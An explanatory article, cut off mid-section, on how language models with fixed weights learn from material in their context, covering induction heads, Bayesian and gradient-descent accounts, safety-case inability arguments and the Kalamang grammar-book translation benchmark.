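# How language models learn new skills from reference material placed in their context

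## What it means for a model to learn from a document

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. It gets most of its abilities from training, a long and costly process in which a developer runs the program over an enormous amount of text and adjusts it to improve its predictions. The developer then releases the model, and people use it without adjusting it further.

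Models can nevertheless gain some abilities after release, without retraining, from text placed in their context. Some languages have so few speakers that almost nothing in them is on the internet, and a model that saw almost no text in such a language during training cannot translate into it. If the same model gets the same request along with a linguist's grammar of the language and a word list, its translation may be partly right, as researchers found with Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea.

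The model may have acquired a skill it had lacked, but only while the grammar was in its context. Or it may have looked up the words and relied on its knowledge of other languages for everything else. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use such a model for unfamiliar work. It also matters for safety, because AI companies have defended releasing their models partly by arguing that the models cannot do certain harmful things, and an ability that a user can add by uploading a file would weaken that defence.

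### Weights, context and memory

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. When someone uses the model, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and feeds them in. The model's context is all the input it has when it answers, including the request, any pasted documents and the conversation so far. The context window is the maximum size of the context. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares the window to "working memory", as distinct from the text used in training.

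Early models could hold a few thousand tokens, enough for a handful of examples. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, 200,000 tokens come to about 500 pages, and the company's newer models take a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for input. At 400 tokens per page, the input can be about 2,300 pages long, enough for a whole grammar book or most technical manuals.

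The model can be written as a function *f* that turns an input into an answer. Without the grammar, the user gets *f*(*q*), where *q* is the request. With the grammar *d* placed before the request, the user gets *f*(*d*, *q*). The function is the same, and only its input is longer. When material in the context improves performance on a task without changing the weights, researchers call this in-context learning. Fine-tuning instead changes the weights through further training, which replaces *f* with a new function *f*′. If the training went well, *f*′(*q*) is a decent translation even without the grammar in the context.

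What a model learns from reading a text lasts only while the text is in its context. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) counts in-context learning as learning but not as training, and lists forgetfulness as its main drawback, because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. A chatbot seems to remember the previous message because the software around it resends the earlier conversation.

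*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, sorts systems that keep learning after release by where the new information is held. It can be held in the context, where it is lost when the session ends, in the weights, or in an outside store, such as a folder of notes or written instructions that the system consults when a task calls for them. A manual in such a folder doesn't change the weights, but for the user its effect can last as long as if the model had been trained on it, provided the manual stays in the folder.

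What a model learns by reading a document is easier to undo than what it learns by fine-tuning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) emphasizes that an operator can remove a harmful document from a store, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Fine-tuning can also damage abilities the model already had, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. It requires data, computing power, and access to the weights or to a service that will adjust them, while reading requires only a document and a text box.

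### Four things in one manual

"Learning from a document" can mean doing several quite different things. For example, a model might be given a 400-page manual, written by a small firm and never put online, for a machine that fills and caps bottles.

Some of what a document contains is plain fact, such as a table entry that gives the tightening torque for a 28-millimetre cap as 1.8 newton-metres. A document viewer's search function could find that number for a user nearly as well as a language model could, so finding it doesn't show that a model has learned to run a bottling line.

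An appendix to the manual contains sixty old fault reports. Each pairs an operator's description ("foam at the neck, third nozzle only") with a two-character code that the manual never defines. To produce the right code for a new description, the model has to treat the old reports as examples to imitate and infer a pattern that nobody wrote down.

The manual also contains rules. One is to reduce the line speed by a tenth of its rated value for every five degrees the hall is below fifteen, except with syrups. If the rated speed is 200 bottles a minute, the hall is at five degrees and the product is apple juice, the line should run at 160 bottles a minute. That number isn't in the manual, so the model can't find it by retrieval alone. It has to recognize that the rule applies, check the exception and calculate the speed.

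The procedure for changing the bottling line from half-litre to one-litre bottles has thirty-odd steps, and some depend on the results of earlier ones. For example, whoever carries it out has to run ten empty bottles through, inspect the caps, and go back to step 12 if any are loose. They must keep track of their progress, respond to what happens, and fill in details the writer left out on the assumption that the reader would be a trained fitter. A model can recite every step correctly and still lose its place when carrying out the procedure.

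Real documents mix different kinds of content. A grammar book has a word list (facts), sentences paired with translations (examples) and statements about word order and endings (rules), but usually no step-by-step procedure for translating, so the reader has to put one together. A single score on a test taken with the book available doesn't show how well a model uses each kind. This matters a good deal for assessing harm, because much of what a person would need for a dangerous specialised task is procedure. Evidence that models are good at finding facts such as torque values does not by itself show that they are good at procedures.

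### Recognising a task and learning one

Even when a document clearly helps, it may do so in either of two ways. The bottling manual might teach the model something about running this machine, or it might prompt the model to use what it learned in training. The training data probably included plenty of text about filling machines, and a few pages of the manual could be enough for the model to draw on it.

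Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave the distinction its usual names. Task recognition means using the context to identify a task that the model can already do and then applying what training supplied. Task learning means picking up a mapping from inputs to answers that training did not supply. They worked with classification, where the context holds inputs *x*₁, *x*₂, … with their labels *y*₁, *y*₂, … and the model must label a new input. If only recognition is going on, the pairing of inputs with labels carries no information for the model:

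$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

A model can be given inputs matched with their labels, or the same inputs and labels with no indication of which goes with which. A set of film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to show what kind of task it is, even if every label is on the wrong review.

Pan and colleagues ran the experiment that the equation suggests, using sixteen datasets and three families of models. In one condition, the examples had their true labels. In another, the labels were random, so only recognizing the task could help. In a third, the researchers replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols that stayed consistent within each prompt. They also removed the wording that revealed the task, so the model had to learn the mapping from the examples.

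With random labels, the models still beat chance, and the smallest GPT-3 model did so by about ten percentage points with only eight examples. Larger models and more examples did not improve accuracy. With arbitrary symbols, the small models did poorly, but accuracy rose with both model size and the number of examples. At sixteen examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well as they had with true labels. Accuracy rose more slowly on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The definitions are still useful, but the numbers come from models that are old and small by present standards, and sorting sentences into categories is very different from changing over a bottling line.

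The definitions are less clear-cut than they look, as the paper acknowledges. A large model given arbitrary symbols may be matching the pattern in the examples to a concept it already has, which would make its task learning a more advanced form of recognition. The manual raises the same problem. Loosening a clamp, aligning a guide rail and running a test batch are all familiar operations, and if the model combines them in an order it has never met, there may be no fact that settles whether it has learned something or only recognised thirty small things in a row. A workable standard is that a model can reasonably be said to have acquired a skill, whatever is going on inside it, if it meets two conditions. It must handle cases that it could not handle before and that the document does not contain, and its answers must follow the document when the document departs from what is usual.

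### Comparisons that can tell them apart

To measure how much a document helps a model on a test, researchers can run the test closed-book, with no relevant reference material in the model's context, and then open-book, with the document added. The difference between the scores is the document's contribution on that test. If the closed-book score is high, the document or something close to it was probably in the training data, which is called contamination. The difference then reveals little about what the model can learn from the document in context.

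A large gap between closed-book and open-book scores does not show how the document helped. Suppose the model answers 20 of 100 questions about the filling machine correctly closed-book and 80 open-book. If the experimenter then deletes the tables of settings but leaves every rule and procedure in place, and the open-book score falls to 30, most of the 60-point gain came from looking up settings.

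An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of the material to see what that part contributed. It is the main tool for separating the effects of a document's different parts. Altering a part can be as informative as removing it. If an experimenter changes the torque in the table from 1.8 to 2.6, or reverses the rule about cold weather, the model's answers will change if it is working from the manual but not if it is working from its training.

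The remaining comparison is with a person who gets the same document and the same amount of time. Without it, a low score is hard to interpret, because the model may have failed to learn or the manual may be so badly written that nobody could learn from it. A high score is also hard to interpret, because the questions may have been easy. The comparison is never quite fair to either side, though, since a fitter has years of experience handling machinery and the model has already been trained on a good part of the written record.

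### The inability argument

A safety case, in the sense used by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, is a structured rationale for thinking that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm if its developer deploys it in a particular setting. The simplest version argues from inability: the system is safe in some respect because it could not do the harmful thing even if it had no safeguards. AI companies relied on this reasoning for years to justify releases, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. Stripped down, it goes like this:

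1. The model failed a test of the harmful task.
2. The test drew out what the model can do.
3. Users will have no more than the test supplied.

Therefore the model cannot do the harm.

Each premise takes considerable work to support. Evaluators usually can't test the harmful task directly, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer exercises chosen so that a model that fails them would also fail at the real task. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work through an example for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Their proxies are security exercises in which the model must find a string hidden in a target system, and the developer has to show that the model does not enable a technical non-expert to perform at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

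Supporting premise 2 takes a different kind of effort, because a model can fail a test it could pass with a better prompt. Under the template's most demanding standard, evaluators try many prompts, give the model tools, build software around it and fine-tune it on demonstrations of the task. They stop only when further work brings little improvement.

Premise 3 is the one that an uploaded document threatens. Clymer and colleagues come close to stating it when they require that the system stay incapable "even as they learn or are modified during the deployment window". Their first example is a system that keeps training after release on hundreds of conversations with biology professors and works out steps it had been missing. Their second is a model with published weights that somebody trains on new data. The weights change in both examples, but a document might also make a model capable while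 its weights stay the same as when it was evaluated.

Goemans and colleagues pointed out a related gap in 2024. A nation state might hold high-quality data that the evaluators lack, such as a private database of software vulnerabilities, and better demonstrations can improve performance. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) broaden the point in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, where they define "asset gain" as the increase in capability when someone combines a model with special material that its developers and testers did not have. They admit that the size of the effect is very hard to estimate because the material is restricted. They cite research in which specialised data sets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have, but that result is about data sets in general and does not measure what a model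 gains by reading.

How seriously to take the threat depends on whether the model is recognising or learning. If a document only cues an ability the model already had, premise 2 is at fault, because the testers missed an ability that better prompting might have found. If the model learns the ability from the document, the testers may have done everything right. None of their prompts would have produced the ability, because some of the information the model needed was in a file they did not have.

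Writers on systems that learn after release disagree about whether a model learns from a document it reads, though the two sides do not address each other on it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative treats reading an uploaded file as looking something up, and holds that an evaluation of a model with fixed weights stays valid until the developer's next update. Pacchiardi and colleagues count adaptation within the context as a level of continual learning, and hold that tests of a system as it stood at release already miss some of what it can become. The first position is roughly correct if reading is only look-up, but if reading can give a model a working skill, an evaluation can be out of date as soon as someone attaches a file. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) likewise says that the dangerous capabilities of systems that learn on the job would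 be harder to determine before release.

Developers can support premise 3 most directly by making the test open-book and giving the model the best material a user could plausibly get. This is laborious but feasible for published manuals and papers. It may not be feasible for trade secrets and classified files, though Goemans and colleagues (in the 2026 paper) suggest building some evaluations with national security authorities.

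Another option is to require a margin of safety. Clymer and colleagues propose that developers also test easier versions of the dangerous task, and rely on the model's inability only if it fails at versions much easier than the real one. The 2024 cyber template likewise uses conservative thresholds. A margin is sensible, but setting its width requires an estimate of how much a document can add to the model's abilities.

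Writers on safety cases also recommend specifying when a case stops being valid. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) asks for explicit limits of validity and for events that trigger a new assessment, including model updates and changes in the scope of deployment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) says that retraining, refreshed data and new tools can invalidate old evidence. The developer makes most of these changes, or can at least see them. But a user who pastes a private manual into a conversation triggers no new assessment unless someone is monitoring what users upload. If the user runs a model with published weights on their own computer, the developer cannot do that monitoring.

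One objection is that the underlying model still limits what any added material can achieve. Goemans and colleagues (2026) reply that even if this limit stays the same, more people can get near it. Their reply is fair for software and computing power, which spread easily, but weaker for rare documents, which by their own account only a limited number of actors hold.

The second concerns the person holding the document. Someone with a complete and usable manual for a harmful procedure already has most of what they need, and the model may add little. The important comparison is between that person working alone and working with the model. To make it, an experimenter would give two groups the same document and only one of them the model. The 2024 template describes experiments in which people attempt proxy tasks with a model's help, and warns that these are expensive and that volunteers may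 be less determined than a real attacker. If the manual is clear and the readers are competent, the two groups should perform about equally well. The group with the model should do better where the text assumes training that the readers lack and the model can make up for it.

None of this matters for a task that a model can already do unaided. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely mainly on inability arguments, and that as capabilities grow, these will be replaced by arguments that a capable system will not cause harm. Documents matter before then, while a model still fails the closed-book test and its developer wants to base a safety argument on that failure.

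## Theory: how a model with fixed weights can learn at all

A language model with fixed weights can behave very differently when given different input, much as a programmable calculator with fixed circuits can run a short program for a calculation its makers never planned for. Theorists disagree about how far this amounts to learning.

Researchers have developed three main accounts of how a model with fixed weights can learn from its context. In the first, a circuit copies earlier patterns. In the second, the model reads the context and selects among tasks it was trained on. In the third, something like training happens inside the network as it reads. These accounts can all be true, because the same computation can be described as a circuit, a statistical ideal and an algorithm.

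### Finding an earlier pattern and continuing it

Most modern language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. One part of each layer, attention, moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The rest is an ordinary neural network that works on each token's vector separately.

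Attention consists of many units called heads. For the current token, a head computes a query, roughly a description of the information useful there. For every earlier token, it computes a key, which it compares with the query, and a value, which is the information to pass on. The better a key matches the query, the more of that token's value the head adds to the current token's vector. Training fixes how each head computes queries, keys and values, but which tokens match depends on the text.

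Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied pairs of heads that together continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose the bottling manual mentions a "Kessler valve", a name that appears nowhere in the training data. To keep things simple, treat each word as one token. When "Kessler" turns up again, the pair works like this:

1. A head in an early layer has already copied into each token's vector a record of the token before it. The vector for "valve" therefore carries the information that "Kessler" came just before.
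2. A head in a later layer, the induction head, looks for tokens that followed "Kessler" earlier in the text and finds "valve".
3. The induction head copies "valve" forward, which raises the probability that the model writes "valve" next.

After a sequence [A][B] … [A], an induction head makes [B] more likely as the next token, whatever A and B are. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by this behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases don't help. Because the pairing of A and B exists only in the context, even this copying is a minimal kind of learning from context.

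A model could not learn much of a foreign grammar by literal copying alone. The paper's larger hypothesis is that similar circuits also complete patterns from approximate matches, and that these circuits account for most in-context learning. For example, if an old fault report pairs "foam at the neck, third nozzle only" with a code, a new report of "froth at the bottle mouth, nozzle three" could match it closely enough for the model to copy the code.

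To test the hypothesis, the researchers followed 34 transformers through training and removed individual heads more than 50,000 times. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, most of this ability appeared during a short phase early in training, just as induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the ability appeared at that time too. Removing these heads from small models greatly reduced the ability. For large models the evidence was mainly correlational, and the researchers rated it as only medium in strength.

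Stronger causal evidence came later, though still from fairly small models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off all the induction heads in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights and tested them on artificial token sequences. The two smaller models' performance fell to chance. The largest did much worse than before but stayed above chance, which may mean that bigger models can also use other mechanisms. Switching off the same number of other heads made little or no difference.

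Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a simplified transformer on a minimal task and found that the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length. This suggests that a model needs more training to learn to use a distant passage than a nearby one, though the result doesn't cover how a trained model reads its context.

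### Choosing among tasks already met

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that in-context learning relies on an ability the model needs during training. Documents follow patterns. A short biography, for example, tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. To predict the next word well, the model must infer the kind of document from the text so far. It uses the same ability to continue a prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" before "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability.

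Let θ stand for a task the model might be facing. Its prediction is then an average over tasks, with each task counting in proportion to how probable the prompt makes it:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\theta} p(\text{answer} \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})$$

Examples change the second factor. Suppose that before any examples the odds are 1 to 99 that the right task is the one in play, and that each example is four times as likely under the right task as under the alternatives. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by four for each example:

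$$\text{odds after } n \text{ examples} = \frac{1}{99} \times 4^{n}$$

After two examples the odds are 16 to 99, a probability of about 14%. After four they are 256 to 99, or 72%, and after six they are 4,096 to 99, or 98%. The model could do the task all along, but to an observer it seems to learn fast, because it goes from almost certainly wrong to almost certainly right in six examples.

If a task's prior odds are zero, no number of examples can raise them, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Xie and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the prompt's task belongs to the family of tasks behind the training data. They prove that, under this assumption and if the examples distinguish the right task clearly enough from the others, the model's predictions become optimal as the number of examples grows. This holds even though a bare list of examples looks unlike ordinary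 training text.

They also built a small artificial dataset to test the idea, with five hidden tasks and about ten million tokens of training text. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. When they trained a transformer on only one of the tasks, extra examples no longer helped. When they prompted one trained on all five with tasks from outside that family, in-context learning failed. Rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, which fits the arithmetic less well, because multiplying the odds by one factor per example gives the same result in any order.

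Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, reach a similar conclusion in a different mathematical framework. They prove that a model trained on a mixture of hidden tasks can efficiently pick up one of those tasks from examples, and they describe this as identifying the task more than learning it.

Whether this means a model can't learn from an unpublished manual depends largely on what counts as a task. If the task is "change this particular machine from half-litre to one-litre bottles", its prior is probably zero. If it is "do what the instructions earlier in the text require", training included an enormous number of examples, and the manual only adds the particulars. Xie and colleagues similarly suggest that a model that has seen only some combinations of meaning and form might handle new ones if it has learned general operations such as copying and reordering,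 though their theorem doesn't cover that case.

How closely real models follow Bayes' rule is also uncertain. A Bayesian learner should not expect its own forecasts to drift in a predictable direction as it sees more data of the same kind, but *AutoElicit* (2024) reports evidence from other researchers that language models' forecasts do. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes a study in which transformers did imitate the Bayesian predictor, and also generalised to kinds of function absent from their training. A trained network may therefore behave as if its prior were wider than the list of tasks it trained on, and the zero in the calculation reflects the idealised model more than any measurement of a real one.

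### Something like training, inside the network

Developers train networks by gradient descent. They measure the error on some examples, change each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attention layer can produce the output that a small inner model would give after one such step on the examples in the context.

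Let the inner model predict *y* as *Wx*, where *W* is a table of numbers. With *N* examples, its error and the change in *W* from one step are

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i - y_i\rVert^2, \qquad \Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)\,x_i^{\top}$$

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If *W* starts at zero, the prediction for a new input after one step is

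$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i^{\top}x_{\text{new}})$$

The right-hand side has the form of attention. The new input is the query, each *x*ᵢ is a key and each *y*ᵢ is a value. The more closely a key matches the query, the more its value counts.

Suppose the hidden rule is "multiply by three", and the context holds the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6). With a learning rate of 0.4, one step moves *W* from 0 to 0.2 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 3. The prediction for a new input of 4 is then 12. Attention gets there without ever writing down *W*, because 0.2 × (3 × 4 + 6 × 8) is also 12. The multiplier 3 came from the context, and the layer's own weights stayed as they were. (One step is exact here only because 0.4 happens to be the right rate. Harder problems take several steps, which a network can spread over several layers.)

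Von Oswald and colleagues checked whether ordinary training finds this solution. They trained a single simplified attention layer on randomly generated problems of this type, each with ten examples. The layer performed as well as one step of gradient descent and made almost the same predictions, and its weights matched the ones the researchers had worked out by hand. Here the network does acquire a mapping it didn't have, at least when the mapping is linear.

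The researchers who made this finding expected it to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) cautions that the result depends on a linear form of attention that practical models don't use, a regression task, and tokens that each hold an input together with its answer. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) objects that any general equivalence is too strong a claim for real models, citing their sensitivity to the order of examples. The formula above adds the examples up, so their order can't affect its result.

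Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, drop most of these restrictions. Take any attention layer followed by a network whose first weight matrix is *W*. Write *A*(*x*) for the attention output when the query *x* stands alone, and *A*(*C*, *x*) for the output when the context *C* precedes it. Now define

$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,[A(C,x) - A(x)]\,A(x)^{\top}}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^{2}}$$

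Multiplying (*W* + Δ*W*) by *A*(*x*) gives *W A*(*C*, *x*), exactly what the network would have received with the context in place. For that query, including the context therefore has the same effect as changing the weights and leaving the context out. In a ten-layer transformer, the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. In tests on linear functions, the implied weight changes also pointed in nearly the same direction as those from fine-tuning on the same examples.

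Reading differs from fine-tuning because Δ*W* depends on the query. Each new request implies a different change to the weights, while fine-tuning makes one change that serves every request. In a one-layer model doing linear regression, Dherin and colleagues approximated these changes with a single one fitted to as many as 100 queries.

A second problem is that the identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, which can't learn anything useful from its context. The paper concedes that the resemblance to gradient descent is partly a matter of algebra. The identity does show that fixed weights are no barrier in principle, since a context can have any effect on one answer that this kind of weight change could have, but whether that effect is useful depends on the training.

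### Wrong labels and new combinations

Pan and colleagues designed their random-label and symbol-label tests partly in response to Min and colleagues (2022), who had found that models do nearly as well with wrong labels in their examples as with right ones. Task selection predicts this result, since even wrong labels reveal what the task is.

Reversing every label is a stricter test than shuffling them. Shuffled labels contain no rule to learn, whereas reversed labels follow a consistent rule that contradicts what the words normally mean. A model that then calls praise "negative" is following its context rather than its training. Neutral symbols avoid the contradiction, but even they can have prior associations. Pan and colleagues noticed that models associate "0" with negative sentiment, so they drew a new pairing of symbols and meanings for every prompt.

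Model size largely explains why the results conflict. Min and colleagues had mostly used models of up to 13 billion weights and 16 examples, and Pan and colleagues found that correct labels matter more in larger models with more examples. According to Pan and colleagues, Wei and colleagues (2023) obtained similar results and also found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, strengthened the model's reliance on the usual meanings of labels more than its ability to learn new ones. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that task recognition and task learning compete during training, and that the more they compete, the worse the model learns from context.

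A new labelling is a very small skill. For procedures, it matters more whether a model can put operations it knows into a new order. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this with a puzzle in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*. The input is a string of ten bits, and the answer depends on whether the bits in two secret positions differ. Each of the 45 possible pairs of positions is a separate task. The researchers trained transformers on some of the tasks, then gave them solved examples of another and asked for the answer to a new string.

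When the examples showed only inputs and answers, the transformers did barely better than chance on new tasks, no matter how many tasks they had trained on. Their performance became nearly perfect as the number of training tasks grew if the examples also showed the intermediate step. A written procedure has some of this advantage over a list of results because it includes the intermediate steps.

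The paper's theorem indicates how far such combining could go. If a procedure has *T* steps and each step is one of *D* operations, there are *D*^*T* possible procedures. A suitable learner that has trained on about *D* ln(100*DT*) of them, chosen at random, can identify a new one from a modest number of examples with at least 98% probability. With ten operations and five steps, that means training on 86 procedures out of 100,000. The theorem assumes unlimited data on each training procedure, and it proves that such a learner exists, but not that a transformer is one. The choice of training procedures is also critical, because a model trained on a badly chosen set can fail on the remaining procedures even if the set includes nearly all the possible ones.

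Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that models were much better at learning combinations of functions from context when their training had included a combination. They trained one small transformer on five kinds of wave function separately, and a second on four of them plus a single sum of two. They then tested both on continuing sums of waves from examples. With more than thirty examples in context, the first model's average error was 0.049, about a third of the error from random guessing. The second model's was 0.0015, and it did well on sums that were not in its training data. They found the same pattern when they started from Llama 3, a large pretrained model.

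Large language models have trained on many texts that combine operations, such as recipes and repair guides, so they are probably more like the second transformer. When a kind of combination rarely appears in text, they may be more like the first.

Two broader studies place in-context learning between recognition and full learning. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) argues that in-context learning satisfies the mathematical definition of learning, but finds in a large set of experiments that its ability to generalise to unseen tasks is limited. Models picked up regularities in the prompt and were sensitive to changes in the data distribution, and their accuracy varied between tasks of similar formal structure. A model that had extracted the underlying rule should have done about equally well on such tasks. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu et al., 2025) concludes that in-context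 learning goes beyond memorising the training data but falls short of an independent symbolic algorithm. Models have improved considerably since both studies, so the limits they measured may have changed.

### Is a document in context only a memo?

In *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) argue that a system that stores notes and reads them back has not internalised anything, and they call the belief that it has "treating a memo as a mind". They compare such a system to a person who writes a lesson in a diary and can use it only by consulting the diary.

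Their formal claim concerns combinations. Suppose a field has *k* basic concepts, and some operation combines any two of them into a right answer. There are then *N* = *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs. One system stores *n* solved pairs and has a frozen model consult them. Another trains its weights on solved pairs. The crucial assumption is that on pairs missing from the store, the frozen model is right at most a fraction *a* of the time, whichever examples it retrieves. Its overall accuracy then can't exceed *n*/*N* + (1 − *n*/*N*)*a*, so reaching a target accuracy *t* above *a* requires

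$$n \geq \frac{t - a}{1 - a}\,N$$

One hundred concepts form 4,950 pairs. If the frozen model gets 60% of new pairs right and the target is 90%, the store needs at least 3,713 solved pairs, three quarters of the total. A system that trains its weights can need far fewer when the combining rule is simple, because the number it needs depends on how complex the rule is rather than on the number of pairs.

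An obvious objection is that a good model can work out the rule from a few examples, or build it from operations it already knows, and then apply it to every pair. In the formula, this raises *a*. At 85% the store needs 1,650 pairs, and at 90% it needs none. Xu and colleagues accept this, cite Abedsoltan and colleagues among the evidence for it, and state that their theorem sets no requirement once the frozen model reaches the target by itself. The theorem therefore gives the number of pairs the store needs where a model can't learn new combinations from context, but it doesn't show that models can't learn them. Whether they can has to be measured field by field.

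The theorem is even weaker evidence against learning from a manual, because the store it considers holds solved cases, while a manual can state the rule. According to the paper itself, rules written in ordinary language can generalise perfectly while they are in the context. The paper also assumes a trained system well suited to the rule, and reports no matched comparison between the two approaches on a frontier model. The experiments it reviews have mixed results. In one, agents that stored their reflections in their weights did better than agents that stored them externally, especially on new types of question. In another, fine-tuning and in-context learning generalised about equally well.

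The reply is also limited because the theorem covers only pairs, while a real procedure may chain thirty operations. If a model carries out each operation correctly 99% of the time and never notices a mistake, it completes all thirty correctly about 74% of the time. At 90% per operation, that falls to about 4%. A model that can compose operations in principle may therefore still fail at most long procedures, unless it can check its work and recover from mistakes.

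None of the replies to the memo argument answers the objection that the model loses its new skill once the document is removed from its context. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones. This limit matters a great deal to someone who wants a system to become more expert over the years, but much less to a user who can attach the same file every morning.

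### Short lists and long books

Nearly all of this theory concerns prompts far smaller than a book. The longest prompts in Xie and colleagues' artificial world held 64 examples of ten tokens each. Von Oswald and colleagues used ten pairs of inputs and answers in most of their experiments, and Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning in texts of 512 tokens. A 500-page manual is hundreds of times longer than any of these. The proofs allow for the same mechanisms at that length but don't predict how well they would work.

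*Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that most theoretical work assumes independent pairs of inputs and labels, while in real text each token depends on those before it. In a grammar book, for example, the chapter on verbs may be unintelligible without the abbreviations defined in the introduction. The paper's bounds allow for this dependence and extend to topics the model has not seen, provided those topics come from the same distribution as the training topics. It is unclear whether a rare language or a trade secret meets that condition.

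A book also consists largely of statements. A grammar may state that the verb comes last, and the reader has to work out how to build sentences that follow this rule. The proofs about task selection and gradient descent start from solved examples and don't separately explain this step. They also assume that the relevant examples come directly before the query, whereas someone with a 500-page manual must first find the three pages that apply.

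## Translating a little-known language from its grammar book

Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a language of the Karas Islands in western New Guinea. The linguist Eline Visser published its first grammar in 2022. A year later Visser, Garrett Tanzer and three other researchers turned the book into a test, Machine Translation from One Book. A model gets the grammar, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, and must translate new sentences between Kalamang and English in both directions.

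In 2024 Google used the test as evidence that its newest model could learn a skill from a long prompt. Other researchers then tested the materials separately and found that most of the benefit came from the book's example sentences and little from its explanations of grammar. It is still unclear whether the explanations helped so little because of the models, the grammar books or the way researchers score translations.

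### The materials and the score

*True Zero Shot MT*, a newsletter article, gives two reasons why Kalamang is a good test of whether a model can learn to translate from a grammar book. The language is essentially absent from the text that models train on, and it has no close relative among widely spoken languages. A model therefore can't rely on its knowledge of a similar language, as a reader of Portuguese can to understand Galician.

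The grammar book is about 500 pages long. *Cartridges* (2025), a paper on compressing long documents into a trained memory, lists the other materials as 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations, a bilingual word list, and two extracts from the book. The extracts, about 50,000 and 100,000 tokens long, are for models that can't fit the whole book in their context.

The book itself also has more than a thousand example sentences. Linguists print such examples in three lines: the original, a gloss that labels each piece, and a translation. In one example, *bal* is "dog", *sor* is "fish" and *na* is "consume", and the ending *=at* on *sor* marks the fish as the thing eaten. A careful reader could infer from this that the object comes before the verb and takes an ending, the kind of rule that a grammar's prose gives explicitly.

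The test's usual measure is chrF, which compares a translation with a reference translation by the short strings of characters they share, up to six characters long. Let *P* be the share of the translation's strings that also occur in the reference, and *R* the share of the reference's strings that occur in the translation. Then

$$\text{chrF} = 100 \times \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}, \qquad \beta = 2$$

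Setting β to 2 gives *R* more weight than *P*. If *P* is 0.5 and *R* is 0.4, the score is 41.7. A variant, chrF++, also counts single words and pairs of neighbouring words, which makes it more sensitive to word order.

Both versions are crude. They penalise a correct translation for using different words from the reference. In *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that a model translating from Manchu, a language of northeast China, scored 24 for "From this point forward, wild animals are abundant" where the reference was "From there onwards beasts were plentiful". A useless translation also scores above zero, because any two strings of letters overlap a little. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scores about 17 when translating into Kalamang with no Kalamang materials.

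A third weakness, which matters more for testing grammar, is that the score gives much more credit for correct vocabulary than for correct grammar. The ending *=at* shows who ate whom, but because it is only two letters long, a translation that omits it loses fewer matching strings of characters than one that gets the word for "fish" wrong.

### One model and one learner

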